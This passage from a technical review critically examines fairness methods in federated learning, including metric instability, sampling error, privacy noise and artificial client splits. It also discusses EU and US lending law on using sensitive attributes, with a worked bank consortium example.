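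Yu and colleagues also test a local fairness penalty, which reduced the equalized odds gap on Income-Sex by only 8% and the demographic parity gap by 6%. This is weak evidence about penalties in general, because they do not state how strong theirs was.

### Groups made of odd and even numbers

The image tests are the least realistic part of the EquFL comparison. They use odd and even classes as the groups, and nobody is harmed if a model reads sevens better than eights. The metric is also hard to interpret, because equalized odds compares examples from different groups that have the same true label, and an odd digit never has the same label as an even one. The reported gaps must depend on some other yes-or-no outcome, which the paper doesn't define.

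In one MNIST test, each client held a single digit, and so a single group and a single label. The reweighing formula then gives every record a weight of 1, so local reweighing should have been identical to FedAvg. But its reported equalized odds gap was 22% larger (0.025 compared with 0.021), and its demographic parity gap was 10% smaller. Unless the two programs differed in some other way, these differences are pure chance. Yu and colleagues averaged five runs and left out the variation between them because it was "minimal", but here it appears to be as large as many of the improvements in their tables.

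Some other MNIST figures look like misprints. When each client held two digits instead of one, FedFB's reported predictive parity gap fell from 0.372 to 0.038, far below EquFL's 0.279. Local reweighing's reported demographic parity gap fell from 0.174 to 0.021. Misplaced decimal points would explain both figures. If they are correct, each of these older methods beat EquFL by a wide margin on one metric.

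### Ratios and small groups

Some fairness scores vary so much that rankings based on them mean little. Abay and colleagues measured the disparate impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's positive rate by the other group's, so that 1 means equal treatment. In their test with one client that was 85% male and another that was 85% female, the ratio averaged 0.84 over three runs, which is inside the acceptable range. But the standard deviation was 0.55, larger than the 0.4 width of that range. The ratio did not vary when they trained on pooled data.

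Ratios become unstable when positive predictions are rare. Suppose a model approves 10 of 100 men and 8 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. If it then approves two fewer men and two more women, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.25, while the difference between the rates moves only from −0.02 to 0.02. With 50 men and 40 women approved, the same four changed decisions would move the ratio from 0.8 to 0.875.

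However, some of the reported instability is not real. In one test of global reweighing, Abay and colleagues list the ratio of the two groups' positive rates as 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.11, and the difference between those rates as −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference must have been negative in all three runs, so every ratio was between 0 and 1, and three numbers in that range cannot have a standard deviation of 1.11. The correct figure may be 0.11.

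Differences between rates are also unreliable when a group is small. The smallest client in the hospital study by Ezzeldin and colleagues had 244 records from nursing assistants. Of these, 39% came from men and 35% had a positive label, meaning above-average stress. If stress was equally common in both sexes, there were about 33 positive records from men and 52 from women. Suppose a perfectly fair model detects 60% of them in both groups. The standard error of the measured equal opportunity gap is then

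$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{33} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{52}} \approx 0.11$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured gap would fall between −0.21 and 0.21. Its average absolute size would be about 0.09, so the model would usually look unfair. These figures assume that every record is available for testing. With only a fifth of them, about 7 from men and 10 from women, the standard error would be 0.24. To reduce it to 0.02, the client would need about 1,200 positive records from each group.

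The same calculation gives a margin of about ±0.09 for all three groups of hospital staff together, even with all 1,560 records. That is larger than the 0.068 difference between the gaps under FairFed and local reweighing. Testing both models on the same people cancels some of the error, but the labels came from daily surveys over ten weeks, so many records describe the same person and contain less information than independent records would.

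Sampling error can also affect training, because FairFed's weights depend on the local gaps. The nursing assistants started with a weight of 0.16. If β were 1 and chance alone moved their gap 0.11 further from the global one, their weight would fall by 0.07 in a single round.

### Artificial clients

Most tests create their clients by splitting a dataset that wasn't originally divided among clients. Taik and colleagues documented how common this is. They searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, for papers up to December 2024 with "federated learning" and either "bias" or a word beginning with "fair". They included networking and economics papers as well as machine learning ones, and removed duplicates, papers in predatory venues and papers they couldn't access. For each of the remaining 121, they recorded the motivation, the definition of fairness, the training stage the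 method changed, and the test data.

Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for. Papers on group fairness often mention finance, justice and healthcare but run their tests on the Adult, COMPAS or CelebA datasets. Only one group fairness paper, on predicting student outcomes, both started from a real federated problem and used real federated data. Of the 26 papers on rewarding clients for their contributions, five addressed real use cases and one ran experiments on relevant data.

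These counts involve some judgement, as Taik and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the hospital study used data from real workers, but a single study had collected that data, and all three clients were groups of staff at the same hospital. The search terms and database may also have missed relevant work. Still, the overall pattern is too strong for a few disputed cases to change.

Artificial clients can make a method look better than it would in practice. FairFed with reweighing removed 90% of the equal opportunity gap on the most uneven Adult split. When Ezzeldin and colleagues used US states as clients, it removed only 19% of that gap and reduced the demographic parity gap by 13% (from 0.102 to 0.089). In the four tests by Yu and colleagues, which also used states, FairFed's effect on the equalized odds gap ranged from a 20% reduction to a 1% increase. The Adult split put almost all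 of one group at one client, and few states are nearly that uneven.

Even tests on the same states are hard to compare. Under plain FedAvg, Ezzeldin and colleagues found a racial demographic parity gap of 0.102 for income, and Yu and colleagues found 0.208. Ezzeldin's team compared white people with everyone else, while Yu's team may have kept several racial categories, which would give a larger number. But FairFed handles only two groups, and Yu's team does not explain how it adapted the method. For sex, the equalized odds gap under FedAvg was 0.061 in the EquFL paper and 0.198 in Chang and Shokri's study of income in the same 51 places. Chang and Shokri's figure was an average of local gaps.

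States are also an imperfect stand-in for the clients in a real federation. The census data differ realistically between states in race, income and population, but they come from one survey, with the same questions and complete records of sex and race. Banks or hospitals may define features differently, lack some of them, or drop out because their computers are too slow. Taik and colleagues criticise tests that assume clients differ only in their data, because unequal resources are one reason people are left out of training.

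They recommend starting from the harm a system could cause and asking who might suffer it at each stage, from choosing the task to deployment. For test data, they point to the census data divided by state and to FLamby, a collection of healthcare datasets for federated learning between institutions, though they consider both limited in scope. They also want researchers to involve the people affected and to report accuracy and group fairness along with which clients take part and which drop out. Developers should keep measuring all of this after deployment, since a benchmark cannot show whether the clients serving a minority group are still taking part a year later.

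## Access to sensitive data: missing attributes, privacy noise and the law

Nobody can measure a gap between groups, before or after deployment, without knowing which group people belong to. The debiasing methods differ in who needs this information and when:

| Method | Group labels on the clients | What the server receives about groups | Group needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reweighing, FairBatch | Yes | Nothing | Only if it is a model input |
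| Prejudice remover, fair linear representations | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| Global reweighing | Yes | Noisy counts by group and label | Only if it is a model input |
| FedFB, FedGFT | Yes | Group counts and contributions to the gap | Only if it is a model input |
| Maximum mean discrepancy penalty | Yes | Group counts and samples of scores | Only if it is a model input |
| FairFed, Fairis | Yes | Fairness figures | Depends on the local method |
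| EquFL | Yes, as a model input | Nothing extra | Yes |
| LoGoFair, FedFACT after training | Yes | Group counts and changes to the corrections | Yes |
| Random changes to decisions | Yes | Nothing | Yes |

All of them need group labels on the clients, even EquFL, whose clients train on the sensitive attribute.

### When group labels are missing

Some clients may not record the sensitive attribute. Suppose three banks each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Banks 1 and 2 record sex and approve half of each group. Bank 3 does not record sex, and approves 60 men and 30 women. The server has figures only from the first two banks, so it measures no gap in approval rates, but the true gap across all three is 0.10. Bank 3 also cannot apply a correction such as global reweighing.

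Voluntary disclosure can also hide a gap. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. All the men state their sex, but only 30 of the approved women and 30 of the refused women do. The approval rate among women who state their sex is 50%, the same as for men. If disclosure were unrelated to the decision, the measured gap would be noisier but about right on average.

One alternative is a proxy, such as guessing ethnicity from surname and postcode. Suppose two groups are the same size, the proxy puts a share $e$ of each in the wrong group, and these errors are unrelated to the decisions. Then

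$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

With 20% errors, a true gap of 0.20 looks like 0.12. A lender that knew the error rate could correct for this, but proxy errors are often related to the decisions. Suppose a postcode proxy classifies everyone in group A correctly but puts 20 of the 100 people in group B into group A, because they live in richer areas. The lender approves 50 of the 100 people in group A, 14 of the 20 misclassified people and 24 of the other 80 in group B. The true gap is 0.12, but the lender would measure 0.23.

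Developers can also train for the worst case without group labels. Chen and colleagues describe a version called good-intent fairness, which improves the model for the client where it performs worst. This is a form of client fairness, so it helps a demographic group only if the group's members are concentrated at particular clients.

A stricter version protects the worst-off people, wherever their records are. It minimises

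$$\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i(w) - \eta,\, 0)$$

over both the model $w$ and the threshold $\eta$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on person $i$ and $n$ is the number of people. At the best threshold, this equals the average loss of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people. If eight people have a loss of 0.2 and two have a loss of 1.2, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ the result is 1.2. No group that makes up at least a fifth of the population can have a higher average loss, whoever its members are. The formula is a sum over people, so clients could compute their parts separately.

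Worst-case training limits how badly the model can serve any large group, but it doesn't equalise anything between groups. A perfect predictor would have no loss and could still have a large demographic parity gap. The people with the highest losses may also be those whose data is mislabelled, and training would then concentrate on fitting those errors. Without group labels, nobody can check whether the gap between men and women has narrowed. Worst-case training is a reasonable precaution when group labels are unavailable, but a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

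### The cost of privacy noise

Clients that do have labels can add noise to what they send. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result:

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$M$ is the noisy calculation, $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of results. $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. If $\delta$ is 0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, no result is more than about 1.5 times as likely with a person's record as without it.

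In global reweighing, clients add noise to the counts they send before training. Abay and colleagues tried six privacy budgets on the Adult dataset, with eight clients and three runs per budget. The table gives the gaps between women and men, with standard deviations. The last column estimates the typical error in the total count of high-income women (about 1,400) if each client adds standard Laplace noise.

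| ε | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 3 |
| 1.0 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.09 | 4 |
| 0.8 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.26 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 400 |

Abay and colleagues conclude that the method works down to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4, below which the F1 score drops sharply. But the spread in the equal opportunity gap was already 0.09 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1.0, and at 0.4 it was 0.26, which is larger than the original bias.

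The privacy noise probably did not cause this spread. At 0.4, the typical error is under 1% of the count, which would barely change the sample weights. Results were also steadier at 0.2, where the noise is twice as large. Something else must have varied between runs, and three runs are too few to show what, so the test doesn't establish 0.4 as a limit. With this much data, more noise would probably be acceptable, although it would distort the counts for small groups sooner.

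The budget also covers only the counts, not the model updates that clients send during training.

Yu and colleagues added noise to the updates themselves. Each client shortened its gradient to a maximum length of $C = 0.05$ and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$. The results on Income-Sex were:

| σ | Equalized odds gap, EquFL | Demographic parity gap, EquFL | Accuracy, FedAvg |
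|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0335 | 0.0266 | 74.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0389 | 0.0400 | 73.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0407 | 0.0422 | 71.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0456 | 0.0520 | 69.6% |

At $\sigma = 0.3$, EquFL's equalized odds gap was 36% larger than without noise, but still below FedAvg's noise-free gap of 0.0611. Yu and colleagues do not report FedAvg's gap with noise or EquFL's accuracy with noise. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the two methods comes from EquFL's correction and how much from a less accurate model.

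They also give no $\varepsilon$, and the protection may be very weak. If one record could change a client's gradient by up to $C$ in each of the 100 rounds, standard accounting gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 700 at $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Training on random batches would lower $\varepsilon$, but a meaningful guarantee would probably need much more noise, which would reduce accuracy further.

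Chen and colleagues report that privacy protection tends to reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. Gradient clipping, which limits how far each record can push a parameter, can cause this. Suppose 900 records from a majority group each push a parameter up by 0.05, and 100 records from a minority group each push it down by 0.5. The total is 45 − 50 = −5, so the parameter falls. If the client limits every record's push to 0.05, the total becomes 45 − 5 = 40, and the parameter rises.

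Debiasing can weaken privacy in turn. Chen and colleagues note that a model trained to do as well on a small group as on others may overfit the small group's few records, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out who was in the training data.

### Checking fairness without seeing the data

A regulator or another client may want proof that the model is fair without seeing anyone's records. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, propose a protocol called CryptoFair-FL. For demographic parity, each client counts its positive and negative predictions for each of two groups, adds noise to the four counts and encrypts them. The server adds up the encrypted counts but cannot read them. A minimum number of clients must then cooperate to decrypt the totals, which give the global gap between the two groups' rates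 of positive predictions.

Ali and colleagues tested the protocol on intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals. Feeding the measured gap back into training reduced the demographic parity gap between white and non-white patients from 0.231 under FedAvg to 0.031, compared with 0.142 under locally fair training. Accuracy fell from 82.3% under FedAvg to 81.1%. Each check took about 44 seconds.

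The paper's privacy claims need more scrutiny. Its formula for $\varepsilon$ divides by the number of clients, but the sum of independent noise from $n$ clients is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as wide as the noise from one. With 30 hospitals, the true $\varepsilon$ could be about five times the stated 0.5. The abstract also gives a success rate below 0.05 for attackers guessing private attributes, but the results table lists rates of 0.49 to 0.52, and random guessing would give 0.5.

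The protocol is "verifiable" only in the sense that clients prove each count lies within a possible range. A hospital with 500 patients could report 45 positive predictions for a group instead of 20, and the proof would still pass. The protocol also needs group labels at every client and a coordinator that the clients partly trust.

A zero-knowledge proof can go further and show, without revealing the inputs, that someone did a calculation correctly. *Certified but Private* (2026) concerns such proofs for properties of neural networks and cites two earlier systems for proving fairness, FairProof and FairZK. A bank might use these techniques to prove that it computed its gap correctly from a fixed set of records. The proof would not show that the records were complete or the group labels accurate, so an auditor would still have to inspect some of the records.

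### European law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation among these categories, but not sex or age. A European bank can therefore use customers' sex to test a loan model under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs an exception to use their ethnic origin. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the prohibition, since the guess is itself data about ethnic origin.

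The EU's AI Act provides an exception for correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems (the organisations that develop them or have them developed). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) and systems that are not high-risk. The new article relies on the GDPR's exception for matters of substantial public interest.

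The processing must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed a weaker test of simple necessity, but legislators restored the stricter one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Several of the article's conditions affect the choice of debiasing method:

| Condition in Article 4a | Likely consequence in a federation |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Clients must consider such data before using real group labels |
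| Other parties do not receive or access the data | Labels stay with each client, and sending individual scores by group is risky |
| The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends | Cutoffs that need each new applicant's ethnicity do not fit |
| Records explain why the processing was strictly necessary | Each client needs its own written justification |

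EquFL does not clearly meet the first condition. Its correction uses synthetic data, but the server can generate that data only if clients have already trained models on the real attribute. A bank could hardly argue that using ethnicity as an ordinary input to a loan model is strictly necessary to correct bias.

Article 4a permits bias correction, but the duty to look for bias and reduce it comes from Article 10, which covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for such uses by 16 months, to December 2027. Banks can already rely on Article 4a to prepare. A separate proposal on data and privacy, still pending in July 2026, could also change the GDPR, according to the same source.

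None of these provisions names a fairness metric. Article 4a refers to discrimination that other EU law prohibits, including indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The closest metric is the demographic parity gap, which compares approval rates between groups. But the law does not require this gap to be zero, because a bank may be able to justify it, for example by showing that its criteria predict repayment and that no less harmful criteria would do.

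### US lending law

US lenders often have no data on applicants' sensitive attributes because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits them from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, lenders must request race, ethnicity and sex on applications for loans to buy or refinance a main home, and they may ask for this information when testing their own compliance with the law.

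Even a lender that has the information generally may not consider it in any aspect of a credit transaction. That makes it very hard to defend separate cutoffs for men and women, random changes to decisions, or any model that takes sex as an input. Reweighing and FedFB are easier to defend because they can produce a model that never uses a person's group, but it is less clear whether a lender may use the attribute in training.

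Until 2026, Regulation B also referred to an "effects test". Under this disparate-impact theory, a lender could be liable, even if it did not intend to discriminate, for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026 and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The same rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes.

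The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the Bureau's interpretation. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015. States have their own laws as well.

The old effects test came closest to requiring demographic parity, though a lender could defend a gap between groups by showing a legitimate business need. The remaining parts of Regulation B concern whether a lender treats people differently because of their group, and they imply no fairness metric. No rule discussed here requires equal opportunity, equalized odds or predictive parity.

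### A consortium of banks

Suppose three European banks share a loan model and want to know whether it treats two ethnic groups equally.

| Bank | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 of 600 | 40 of 100 |
| 2 | 120 of 300 | 60 of 200 |
| 3 | 70 of 100 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 490 of 1,000 | 100 of 301 |

Each bank may hold the ethnicity of its own applicants if it meets the conditions in Article 4a. It should not pass those records to the other banks or to the company that runs the server. Sharing counts is safer, because a count that cannot be linked to anyone is no longer personal data. But bank 3's counts would reveal that its only applicant from group B was refused. With secure aggregation, the server would see only the banks' combined totals, which give rates of 49% and 33%, a gap of 0.16.

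If bank 3 later left, comparing the old and new totals could still expose that applicant. Adding noise once to the approved and refused totals, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, would change group B's approval rate by only about one percentage point.

The server can then compute a correction from the totals, such as the weights in global reweighing or the direction of the gap in FedGFT, and each bank applies it to its own records. Applicants' ethnicity records stay at the banks, and individual lending decisions don't use them. The maximum mean discrepancy penalty would be harder to justify, because each bank would have to send individual applicants' scores labelled by group. LoGoFair would need every new applicant's ethnicity and would apply different cutoffs to different ethnic groups, which would probably count as direct discrimination.

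Under the AI Act, a company that puts the loan system into service under its own name is a provider. If the server company does this, the banks are deployers. If a bank does, the Act requires a written agreement between the bank and the company that supplies the model, covering the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. A bank that substantially modifies the system may also become a provider, so fine-tuning the shared model or changing its cutoffs could bring new duties.

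Whatever its role under the AI Act, each bank remains responsible for its own lending decisions. An applicant who suspects discrimination would complain to the bank that refused the loan, and the bank could not answer just by pointing to a small global gap. But if every bank treats its own applicants equally and the banks together still approve one group far more often, there may be no single bank to hold responsible. The agreement should state which local and global gaps the banks will measure, how large a gap they will accept, and who must act when the model exceeds it.

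In a consortium of US banks making car loans, members generally could not ask applicants for their race or sex. They might collect this information for a voluntary compliance test, or use proxies to estimate the gap between groups. Their home-loan records would contain both attributes, but a correction learned from home buyers might not work for car buyers.
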